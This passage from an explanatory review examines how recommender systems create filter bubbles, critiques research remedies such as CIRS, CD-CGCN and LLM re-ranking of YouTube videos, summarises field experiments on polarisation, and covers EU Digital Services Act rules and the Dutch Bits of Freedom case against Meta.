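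Logé's measure uses the vectors a recommender has already learned for its items. It adds up the distances between every pair of items in a list, then divides by the largest total possible for a list of that length. If the result is below the minimum, the system removes the item closest to the others and adds a more distant one. The replacement must have a predicted rating at least as high as the lowest in the original list, but the system relaxes this rule if it can't otherwise reach the minimum.

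Logé has not yet tested the proposal or established what the minimum should be. Her measure needs no topic or political labels, so it is easy to apply to many kinds of content. But a left-leaning political video may be closer to a right-leaning one than to a cooking video, so adding cooking videos could bring a one-sided political feed up to the minimum.

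## Can deep-learning recommenders be trained to avoid filter bubbles?

Engineers can train deep-learning recommenders to recommend a wider variety of items, often with little or no loss of accuracy in tests on stored data. But most of these tests use films, books, places or short videos, and researchers in this field usually take "filter bubble" to mean recommending too much of the same kind of item. Their results therefore don't show that training can stop a recommender from giving people only one side of politics. Language models can re-rank political videos, but how one-sided the resulting list is depends heavily on their instructions.

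### Why training on clicks leads to repetition

A deep-learning recommender combines the vectors for users and items in a neural network, which can capture more complicated patterns than multiplying them can. Like simpler systems, it learns to score the items people chose above the ones they didn't, and nothing in this training rewards variety. For someone who mostly watches videos about coffee, the tenth coffee video may score higher than the best news video, because the network scores each video without considering the other nine.

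The feedback loop adds to the problem. Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Causal Inference in Recommender Systems* that a missing click may mean only that the system never showed the user the item. Training can still treat the missing click as a lack of interest.

Tang, Huang and Sang (2025), in *Mitigating Filter Bubble from the Perspective of Community Detection*, measured how much recommenders exaggerate existing habits. They used records from the location-sharing app Gowalla and sorted users and places into densely linked communities. On average, 78% of the places in a user's history belonged to the user's own community, compared with about 90% of the top 20 recommendations. The recommenders also exaggerated the opposite habit. For users who mostly chose places outside their own community, the share of places from that community was almost 5 percentage points lower in the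 recommendations than in their histories.

### Training a system to expect boredom

Most recommenders are built on the assumption that a person who likes dance videos will like the thirtieth in a row as much as the first. In *CIRS*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022) built a system without this assumption. They first examined 34 million views by 7,176 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, during one week in August 2020. The more videos with the same tag a person had watched in the past hour, the less of each video they watched and the less time they spent reading its comments.

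The researchers took this as proof that repetition lowers satisfaction, but the data can't establish that. Someone who watches 50 videos with the same tag in an hour can spend an average of at most 72 seconds on each. People who skip quickly will therefore tend to have a high count and watch a small share of each video, even if repetition doesn't bore them.

CIRS first learns a model of each user from past records. The model separates a person's interest in an item from the effect of seeing too much like it:

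satisfaction = interest / (1 + overexposure)

overexposure = α × β × Σ exp(−(*t* / τ) × *d*)

The sum covers the items the person has already seen in the session. For each one, *t* is the time since it appeared and *d* is how different it is from the new item. The constant τ (tau) sets how quickly the effect fades, α is how easily this user gets bored, and β is how quickly people tire of this item. The system estimates α and β from the records. In the Kuaishou data, α was higher for more active users and β was higher for more popular videos.

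Suppose someone has just watched three cooking videos, and the system must choose between another cooking video and a football video. The user's interest is 0.9 for the cooking video and 0.6 for the football video. Let α × β be 0.5 and τ be one step. If *d* is 0.2 between two cooking videos and 2 between a cooking video and a football video, overexposure is 1.02 for cooking and 0.08 for football. Predicted satisfaction is then 0.9/2.02 = 0.45 for the cooking video and 0.6/1.08 = 0.56 for the football video, so the system shows the football video next.

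Oddly, under this formula, if two items are identical by the chosen measure, *d* is 0 and the penalty never fades during the session. For Kuaishou, the researchers measured difference by category, so this applies to any two videos with the same categories.

The system then learns a policy for choosing items through reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to maximise the total reward over a whole session. It trains on the user model instead of real people, and the reward shrinks whenever it recommends something too similar to recent items.

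Gao and colleagues tested CIRS on simulated shoppers from the online marketplace Taobao, and on a Kuaishou dataset in which almost every user had watched every video. The dataset contained real reactions to each video, but not to long runs of similar ones, so they added a rule that made users "feel bored then quit" after too much repetition. They measured each user's total satisfaction before they quit, rather than recall or the variety of a list.

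CIRS had the highest total satisfaction in both main tests. On the Kuaishou data, a method that balanced favourites against trying other items ended with the highest satisfaction per video but the shortest sessions. CIRS learned to keep users for the maximum of 100 videos, but so did a version without the overexposure formula. CIRS did better with the formula there because it chose more satisfying videos, not because it prevented boredom for longer.

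The researchers had set a rule that repetition would drive people away, so a system trained to avoid repetition was bound to have an advantage over ordinary recommenders. But for the most easily bored users, CIRS did worse than DeepFM, the ordinary neural recommender it used to estimate interest.

Later work has kept the idea of planning for a whole session. *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation* (2023) trained policies on stored records from the same Kuaishou data. It found that policies staying closer to the records predicted immediate interest better, but recommended more from the largest categories, and simulated users quit sooner. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) brings language models into this research.

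### Letting users discount their own past

CIRS decides for the user when they have had enough of something. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *User-controllable Recommendation Against Filter Bubbles*, proposed that people should decide for themselves. Their system would warn users whose recommendations had become narrow and offer four kinds of command:

- more of what another group likes, such as younger users
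- less restriction by the user's own group, such as their age
- more of a chosen category, such as action films
- less of the category that dominates their history.

Changing the age in a user's profile has little effect by itself, because the system has also learned a personal vector from the user's past choices, and those choices already reflect their age. Retraining the system after every command would be too slow. The researchers instead used counterfactual inference, which estimates what would have happened if one thing had been different. Here it estimates how the system would score an item if the user had no personal vector:

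new score = (1 − α) × full score + α × score without the personal vector

In this formula, α is the strength of the command. Suppose a war film scores 0.80 with the personal vector and 0.40 without it, while a comedy scores 0.60 with it and 0.70 without. The war film ranks first when α is 0, but the comedy ranks first once α exceeds 0.4. At 0.5, for example, the comedy scores 0.65 and the war film 0.60.

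For commands about categories, the system also adds a bonus to every item outside the user's largest past category. It can use changes in other people's tastes to predict which category the user will want next, and give that category a larger bonus.

The researchers tested commands about age on 7,643 users of a video service. They used the isolation index, which ranges from 0 (two groups get the same mix of items) to 1 (they have no items in common). With a standard model called a factorisation machine, the method reduced the index between age groups from 0.108 to 0.078. Recall rose slightly, from 7.58% to 7.67%, and the average number of categories in a list of ten rose from 9.52 to 9.88. A conventional diversity method achieved almost the same number of categories but reduced the index only to 0.103.

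The method didn't always increase variety. With a neural version of the same model, it again reduced isolation, from 0.114 to 0.076, but the number of categories fell from 10.27 to 9.90. Recommendations for different age groups can therefore become more alike while individual lists become narrower.

The table shows the results for commands to move away from the largest past category. "Category bonus only" leaves out both the counterfactual step and the prediction of new interests.

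| Data and method | Recall | Share from largest past category | Categories in list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films, original model | 6.6% | 59.9% | 8.66 |
| Films, category bonus only | 7.6% | 10.0% | 8.94 |
| Films, full method | 7.7% | 24.7% | 9.12 |
| Books, original model | 1.2% | 53.5% | 3.02 |
| Books, category bonus only | 1.8% | 0.3% | 3.02 |
| Books, full method | 1.7% | 2.1% | 2.08 |

Most of the improvement in recall came from the simple bonus. For books, the full method also left people with fewer categories than they had at the start.

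Wang and colleagues simulated these commands by selecting people whose favourite category had changed between the training data and the test data, and assuming they had asked to leave the old one. For these people, moving the old category down was almost certain to improve recall. The results show that a system can respond well to a correct command, but they do not measure how often people would give one.

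In another test, the system received the name of the category each person had actually moved to. Recall for films rose to 21%, but every recommendation came from that category. For books, which had only one category each, the average list contained a single category, so a user who asks for more of one thing can end up in a new bubble.

*AgentRecommender* (2026) continues the work on user control, using language-model agents to let people customise recommendations on their own side rather than through the platform.

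### Hiding a user's community from the system

Tang and colleagues designed a system, CD-CGCN, that does not rely on users knowing they are in a bubble and asking to leave it. It is meant to remove information about a user's community from the vectors. They found communities with the Louvain algorithm, which groups users and items that have many links with each other and few with the rest. It found 18 communities in the Gowalla data, nine in a set of Amazon book records and six in a set of film ratings.

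An ordinary recommender first produces vectors for users and items. A graph network then combines each user's vector with those of the items they chose. It gives more weight to items from the communities that dominate the user's history, to make the user's community easier to detect. A second network, the discriminator, tries to identify that community from the combined vector.

The two networks train against each other, a method called adversarial training. The discriminator learns to identify communities more accurately, while the recommender learns vectors that predict people's choices but make the discriminator fail. If this works, items from other communities no longer start with a disadvantage.

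During training, the system also makes more frequent use of unchosen items from the user's own community as examples of what not to recommend. After training, it mixes the new scores with those of the original recommender. The two sets of scores count equally for a user with an average share of items from their own community, and the new scores count more for users with more concentrated histories.

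The researchers tried CD-CGCN with four recommenders. The table shows the top 20 recommendations from LightGCN, a widely used graph-based recommender. MMR is the re-ranking method that penalises similarity, applied here to communities.

| Data and method | Recall | Share from own community |
|---|---|---|
| Gowalla, LightGCN | 18.3% | 90.9% |
| Gowalla, with MMR | 18.5% | 89.4% |
| Gowalla, with CD-CGCN | 18.5% | 88.6% |
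| Amazon books, LightGCN | 4.2% | 80.8% |
| Amazon books, with MMR | 4.1% | 74.4% |
| Amazon books, with CD-CGCN | 4.5% | 74.0% |
| Films, LightGCN | 19.9% | 65.1% |
| Films, with MMR | 19.7% | 61.9% |
| Films, with CD-CGCN | 20.3% | 59.4% |

CD-CGCN improved both measures in every case, but only modestly. On Gowalla, about 18 of the 20 recommendations still came from the user's own community. For books, simple re-ranking reduced that share almost as much, though with slightly lower recall.

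Mixing in the original scores was essential. Without it, the share from the user's own community fell to 62% for books, but recall dropped to 4.0%, below the original recommender's. The discriminator contributed less to accuracy than one might expect of adversarial training. Without it, recall for books was still 4.4%, although the share from the user's own community rose to 78%.

CD-CGCN trains against the same community labels that the main measure uses, so the measure is likely to favour it. Tang and colleagues also measured how unevenly each list was spread over all the communities. For films with LightGCN, CD-CGCN made lists slightly more uneven (from 0.736 to 0.741, where 1 is the most uneven), while MMR made them less uneven. A list can contain less from the user's own community because it contains more from one other large community.

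### Learning more from a conversation

A person's clicks may also give too limited a picture of their tastes. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *FacetCRS*, tried to learn more from what people say to a conversational recommender, which discusses what they want and then suggests something. The system builds four descriptions, or facets, of a person's preferences:

- the films, people and other named things in the conversation, with related ones from an online database
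- the words the person uses, with related words
- the conversation as a whole, including how their wishes change
- reviews of the films under discussion.

A neural network combines the facets to choose a film and write a reply. If someone mentions a director and then asks for something less gloomy, the system can find the director's other films in the database and use the conversation to avoid the bleakest ones.

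The researchers used about 10,000 English-language conversations about films and another 10,000 in Chinese. In English, the correct film was among the top ten recommendations 20.2% of the time, compared with 18.3% for the best earlier system. In Chinese, the figures were 3.4% and 3.2%. The average number of categories covered was 7.64 in English, compared with 6.90 for the best alternative, and 10.82 in Chinese, compared with 9.14. The isolation index was also lower than for any other system, at 0.086 in English and 0.090 in Chinese.

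FacetCRS is trained only to choose the right film and produce the right reply, so the added variety did not come from optimising for it. This makes the result more informative than a test in which training and evaluation use the same measure. But a low isolation index is not evidence of varied recommendations, although Zheng and colleagues treat it as such. The index would be 0 if everyone got the same ten action films.

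It is also unclear which facet helped. The researchers removed each one in turn, but reported only how this changed the variety of words in the system's replies. The comparison included no system newer than 2021, so it doesn't show that FacetCRS would widen recommendations more than a current chatbot would.

### What tests on stored data leave out

All four methods come from research that cites Pariser or borrows his term, but none of the tests measured political opinions or the slant of political content. Topic-based measures can show more variety even when a list contains no opposing view.

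Stored data also can't show how someone would respond to an item they never saw. Recall counts an unfamiliar recommendation as wrong if it isn't in the person's record, even if they would have enjoyed it, so a varied list can look worse than it is. The opposite problem can also go unnoticed, because a list may contain many unfamiliar items that the person would ignore.

Most of the tests cover only one round of recommendations, but the feedback loop develops over many. Tang and colleagues left repeated rounds for future work. CIRS simulates a sequence of recommendations, but only within a single session, and it assumes that a person's underlying interests stay the same, so it can't show whether a more varied feed would give people new interests after several months.

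Experiments that randomly assign different recommendations to real users would avoid many of these problems, but they are expensive, and poor recommendations can annoy users and cost the platform money.

### Can someone who wants to leave a bubble get out?

A recommendation list can be narrow because of the system or because the user wants it that way. In *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (December 2025), Feng, Xu and colleagues tried to separate the two causes with bubble escape potential, a measure of how much difference a user's own effort makes.

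The researchers used a language model to play 200 people with tastes drawn from real film or book records. In one simulation, all 200 had instructions to try things outside their usual tastes. In the other, the same 200 had instructions to rely on the recommendations. Each simulation lasted eight rounds, with the recommender retraining after each one. For each round, the researchers calculated

escape potential = categories shown to explorers / categories shown to passive users

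and then averaged the results. If explorers see 12 categories and passive users see 10, the score is 1.2. A lower score means that exploring makes less difference, which the researchers interpret as a stronger bubble.

More accurate recommenders tended to have lower scores. For films, a system that used the order of people's past choices scored 1.24 and included the correct film in its top 20 about 26% of the time. A system that recommended films at random scored 1.35 but almost never included the correct film.

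The random system's score suggests a flaw in the measure. A random recommender ignores what users do, so lists of the same length should be equally varied for explorers and passive users, giving a score of about 1. The score probably differs from 1 because explorers, whose activity the researchers had also set to the highest level, looked at more pages. If so, the measure partly reflects how long people keep looking, not just how well the system responds to them.

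Feng and colleagues also found that replacing up to 30% of recommendations with random ones lowered the score slightly. They concluded that a little randomness doesn't help people escape filter bubbles. But if random items add two categories to both groups in the example above, the score falls from 12/10 = 1.20 to 14/12 = 1.17, even though everyone sees more categories. The fall may therefore result from using a ratio.

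The simulated people only roughly matched real ones. Their preferences agreed with those of the people they imitated about 68% of the time, and they gave the lowest rating to 0.1% of films, compared with 5.6% in the real data. The measure still addresses a question that counting categories can't answer, and researchers could use it better by giving explorers and passive users the same number of recommendations.

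### Language models as recommenders

Language models can read what is said in a video, so they can respond to its politics as well as its topic. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested how they use this information. The researchers didn't train the models for the task. They gave each model summaries of ten videos a person had watched and of 30 videos YouTube had recommended next, and told it to rank the 30.

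The viewing records came from American adults in 2021 and 2022. Automated accounts had replayed them to collect YouTube's recommendations. The full set contained 9,848 overlapping sequences from 97 people, but the main analysis covered only right-leaning viewing because there was much less left-leaning viewing.

Under one set of instructions, the model only had to match the viewer's recent viewing. Under the other, it also had to broaden the range of topics and political views and rank conspiratorial or extreme videos lower. The researchers measured how often a video from the viewer's own side ranked above one that wasn't. A score of 0.5 means the order favours neither.

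YouTube's own order scored 0.50. When instructed only to personalise, the three models scored between 0.59 and 0.71, and their top ten videos covered a narrower range of political positions than YouTube's. The additional instructions lowered the models' scores by 0.13 to 0.24 and widened the range to about that of YouTube's order, but not clearly beyond it.

The table uses the same scale to show how often conspiratorial or extreme videos ranked above others. YouTube's order scored 0.48.

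| Model | Personalisation only | With the additional instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0.62 | 0.29 |

With the additional instructions, the order matched people's viewing less closely than with personalisation alone, but still at least as closely as YouTube's order did. The models also differed in ways that the instructions don't explain. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't promote extreme videos even when told only to personalise. In a separate test, it refused 590 of 600 requests to give priority to partisan content.

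The researchers also created artificial viewing histories to test whether the models matched videos by topic or by politics. For abortion and immigration, the models ranked videos on the same topic highly even when they came from the other political side. For elections, they tended to favour videos from the same side over videos on the same topic. When every video was about the same topic, all the models favoured the side that matched the history. A system can therefore sort people by politics without being instructed to, because political language is part of what makes two videos similar.

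These scores measure only the order of the 30 videos, so YouTube's order could score 0.50 even if 28 of them leaned right. Ghasemian and colleagues also used a language model to label the videos, and human reviewers confirmed only 62% of those it marked as conspiratorial or extreme. Nobody used the reordered lists, so the experiment can't show whether people would have clicked on the opposing videos.

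## Do the remedies work with real users, and what choices does the law give them?

Changing a recommender system can lead people to watch more news from a wider range of sources, but it has done little to change their political attitudes. In the largest field test, new ranking methods reduced dislike of the other party only slightly. In the European Union, the biggest platforms must offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram, however, could not reliably keep that feed until a court intervened. It is still unclear how many people want such a feed.

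### Nudging YouTube towards news

In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) tested two ways of getting people to watch more news. They recruited 2,142 Americans who used YouTube more than once a week and asked them to install a browser extension for four weeks in the winter of 2022–23.

In the second and third weeks, the extension played a news video in the background every ten minutes for one group, so that YouTube would treat news as one of the person's interests. Of every four videos, one came from a left-leaning outlet, two from centrist outlets and one from a right-leaning outlet. A second group saw a banner about the benefits of news, with a button to YouTube's news section. A control group used YouTube as usual. The analysis covered the 1,188 people who watched enough videos.

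| Group | News recommended, week 1 | News recommended, weeks 2–3 | News watched, week 1 | News watched, weeks 2–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background videos | 7.9% | 16.4% | 4.5% | 18.7% |
| Banner | 8.9% | 7.7% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| Control | 8.3% | 7.7% | 4.2% | 3.6% |

People in the first group watched about one more news video per active day than the control group. In the fourth week, after the background videos had stopped, the difference was still about a quarter of a video. The banner had no detectable effect, and only 12.7% of the people who saw it clicked the button. Most participants already agreed that news was important, so a reminder may have added little.

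The background videos also made recommendations less one-sided. On a scale where 0 is neutral and positive scores are conservative, the average score of news and political videos recommended to very conservative users fell from 0.35 before the treatment to 0.24 afterwards. For very liberal users, it moved from −0.13 to −0.02. But people still chose videos that were more one-sided than their recommendations. The average score of the videos very conservative users watched fell from 0.59 to 0.46. These figures are uncertain because fewer people were active in the final week.

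Watching more news had no measurable effect on affective polarisation, political participation, the accuracy of people's beliefs or their support for democratic norms. This part of the study is weaker than the part on viewing. Yu and colleagues related attitudes to how much news people had watched, instead of simply comparing the randomly assigned groups, and measured attitudes after only two weeks of treatment.

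Neither treatment reduced the time people spent on YouTube. The platform could probably achieve something similar by ranking news higher, without any fake viewing.

### Prominent news and optional variety

Position matters on news sites, as it does on YouTube. In the field experiment *Nudges for news recommenders* (2025), people were more likely to select environmental news, and remembered more of it, when it was placed prominently. Simplifying the articles did not have this effect. Neither change reduced satisfaction. However, a prominent article about the environment doesn't necessarily present an opposing view.

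*Beyond Centralization* (2026) tested a system that let people switch between standard and more diverse rankings. The click rate was 65.4% with the standard ranking and 62.1% with the diverse one, and participants changed their settings 248 times. The researchers concluded that diversity works best as an option that users control. However, the drop in clicks was small, and clicks don't show whether people learned more from the diverse ranking. If diversity is optional, the people with the narrowest habits may be the least likely to turn it on.

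### Five new rankings over six months

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. They randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives, three of which they had chosen through a competition among researchers. A browser extension rearranged, removed or added posts as each feed loaded.

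The main measure of affective polarisation combined people's feelings about the two parties with how comfortable they were having friends from the other side. The table shows each ranking's effect in standard deviations.

| Change to the feed | Effect on polarisation |
|---|---|
| Moved up posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Did the same, and moved down posts containing insults or outrage | −0.042 |
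| Replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about each party | Not significant |
| Replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties | Not significant |
| Added news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics | −0.044 |

Across all five rankings, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1-point change that Piccardi and colleagues found on X. But the earlier figure covers only warmth towards the other party, so the new effect is smaller than the comparison suggests.

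The result could also be due to chance. The researchers tested ten main outcomes, and if those were independent and the rankings had no effect on any of them, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level. The estimates for all five rankings pointed in the same direction, which is evidence of a real effect, but less than it seems, because the researchers compared every ranking with the same control group. If that group happened to become unusually polarised, all five rankings would look effective.

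The platforms lost little user time. People spent about 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. Users also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Their experiences worsened most under the ranking that added news, which was also one of the two that significantly reduced polarisation. The researchers suggest that news can be upsetting, and that the added posts may have displaced ones people valued. Even this group did not become better informed about the news.

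The extension worked only on desktop computers, so it left people's phone feeds unchanged. The effect might be larger if a platform adopted one of these rankings for everyone, since politicians and other popular accounts might then write less hostile posts to reach more people. The experiment could not test this.

### Could showing people the other side backfire?

A common objection to adding opposing views is that people may ignore them, or argue against them and become more convinced of their own. There is some evidence for both.

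The YouTube experiment fits the first, since people watched more balanced news without changing their attitudes. The best evidence here for the second comes from Ludwig and colleagues, whose balanced news recommender increased affective polarisation among Germans with extreme views but reduced it among moderates.

Stray and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Levy in which subscribing to news outlets with opposing views reduced people's polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations, or just under one point on the 100-point scale. Stray and colleagues found a similar effect from added news, although theirs came from across the political spectrum.

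An average can hide a backlash among some people. If 800 moderates become one degree warmer towards the other party and 200 strong partisans become four degrees colder, the average change is zero, even though a fifth of the people have become more hostile. Yu and colleagues looked for such a split and found that the effect of news on affective polarisation did not vary with the strength of people's partisanship. A general backlash therefore looks unlikely at the levels of exposure researchers have tested, but one among people with extreme views remains possible.

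The ranking that challenged stereotypes did not significantly reduce polarisation, and it made people's experience of the platforms worse. It used posts in which, for example, a liberal took a typically conservative position, because people may listen more to someone they expect to agree with.

### What users can switch off

Users can turn off some personalisation without waiting for platforms to change their ranking, but each control removes only some of the reasons results differ.

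| Control | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| "Try without" link on a Google results page | Changes based on the person's account record | Location, language, device and recent searches |
| Private browsing, without signing in | Account history and cookies from ordinary windows | Location, language, device and recent searches in the private window |
| Disconnecting Gmail, Drive or other accounts from Google's AI Mode | Information from those accounts | Past activity in Search, location, language and the wording of the question |
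| Non-profiled feed on a social network | Ranking based on the person's profile | The accounts the person follows |

The first two controls may change search results very little, because location accounts for more of the difference than individual history does.

On a social network, switching feeds can have a larger effect, but people may keep following accounts they found through the algorithm, as the experiment on X suggested. A chronological feed can also contain more untrustworthy content, as it did on Facebook and Instagram in 2020.

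### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is an EU law on the duties of online platforms and search engines. Its definition of a recommender system is broader than the one used here, because it includes software that orders the results of a search. Three of its articles bear directly on personalisation:

- **Article 27** requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main criteria their recommender systems use and why these matter. If a platform offers several ways of ranking, users must be able to switch between them easily, from the part of the site or app where the ranked items appear.
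- **Article 38** requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one option that isn't based on profiling. According to *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), this also applies to the selection of advertisements.
- **Article 40** gives researchers access to data from these very large services so that they can study risks to society.

The Act doesn't require platforms to publish the exact weight they give to a person's profile, and their explanations aren't always reliable. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of TikTok accounts that had never posted a comment. TikTok explained 34% of the videos these accounts received by saying that the user had commented on similar videos.

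Independent auditors are supposed to check compliance every year. Solarova and colleagues examined the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, published in late 2024. The auditors used methods from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents and interviewing staff, and their approaches to the same rules varied widely. Solarova and colleagues recommend adding tests with simulated users. These could check whether a feed that a company describes as non-profiled really ignores a user's history.

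### Bits of Freedom against Meta

The most important case so far on users' choice of feed was brought against Meta by a Dutch digital rights group, Bits of Freedom, rather than by a regulator. Meta offered a non-profiled feed, but on Instagram for Android, users had to go through several menus to reach it, according to EU DisinfoLab (2025). They had to switch back to the profiled feed to read their direct messages, and the app returned to that feed every time they opened it.

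In April 2025 Bits of Freedom, Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte and two other organisations filed a complaint about this under the DSA (Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, 2025). In September Bits of Freedom sued Meta, hoping for a change before the Dutch election on 29 October. On 2 October the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to remember Dutch users' choice of feed when they moved around or reopened its apps and websites, and to make the non-profiled option easy to reach. Fabbri (2026) reports that the court considered making people repeat their choice a breach of the Act because it wears them down.

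Meta had two weeks to comply, but the day before the election the appeal court suspended enforcement until the end of the year, so the ruling did not change Dutch voters' feeds in time. Meta introduced the new design on 6 January 2026, although about 4% of users had to wait until at least mid-March.

On 10 March the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would reach the new limit after 100 days of non-compliance instead of 50. Bits of Freedom had asked for a limit of €100 million. The court did not rule on the features missing from the non-profiled feed, because Bits of Freedom had not made a formal claim about them.

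By August, Meta appeared to be following all the orders, according to Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026). Meta has appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will consider whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. In the earlier appeal, Meta had dropped its challenge to the finding that it broke the DSA, but said it would contest the finding in separate proceedings. The orders cover only the Netherlands, and a win could let Meta restore the old design there. If Bits of Freedom wins, the ruling could influence how courts elsewhere in the EU read Articles 27 and 38.

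### What the European Commission has done

The European Commission is the main enforcer of the DSA against very large platforms and can fine them up to 6% of their annual turnover. Fabbri notes that, as of July 2026, the Commission had not issued an official interpretation of the rule on switching between feeds. Meta has argued that the Commission and European regulators should decide the issue, not national courts.

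The Commission has focused more on addictive design and mental health. On 6 November 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the DSA because its "For You" feed can create "rabbit holes". The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a feedback loop in which users who interact with one kind of video are shown more like it, including videos about sadness, isolation or body image. Isola's *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (2026) explains that the finding rests on Articles 34 and 35, which require very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems create.

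This loop resembles the one behind the filter-bubble thesis, but the Commission is concerned about harm to vulnerable people, not political division. The finding is provisional. It was the fifth of its kind against TikTok, which had not yet faced far-reaching consequences, according to Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026).

Researchers have also had trouble getting data from platforms. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Meta and TikTok had made it too difficult for researchers to get public data, often leaving them with partial or unreliable information (Slaughter and May's *TikTok and Meta found to have breached DSA*). New rules on access to data that platforms don't publish took effect on 29 October 2025 (PPC Land's *EU finds TikTok and Meta in breach of Digital Services Act*). This unpublished data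 could help researchers separate the effects of ranking from those of users' own choices.

### How many people choose the non-profiled feed?

Fabbri reports that in August 2025 the Commission invited bids for research on topics including how often people switch to a non-profiled recommender system.

Some other optional controls get little use. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk* cites internal Meta and TikTok documents reporting that fewer than 2% of minors used many of the companies' safety tools. But teenagers may have particular reasons to avoid screen-time limits, so this is weak evidence of how many adults would choose a different feed.

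Some people who try a non-personalised feed switch personalisation back on because they find the alternative much less relevant and engaging, according to the interview study *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025). But 24% of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' 2023 experiment were already using X's chronological feed when it began. Although they were American volunteers rather than a representative sample of users, the figure suggests that demand for an alternative can go well beyond a tiny minority.
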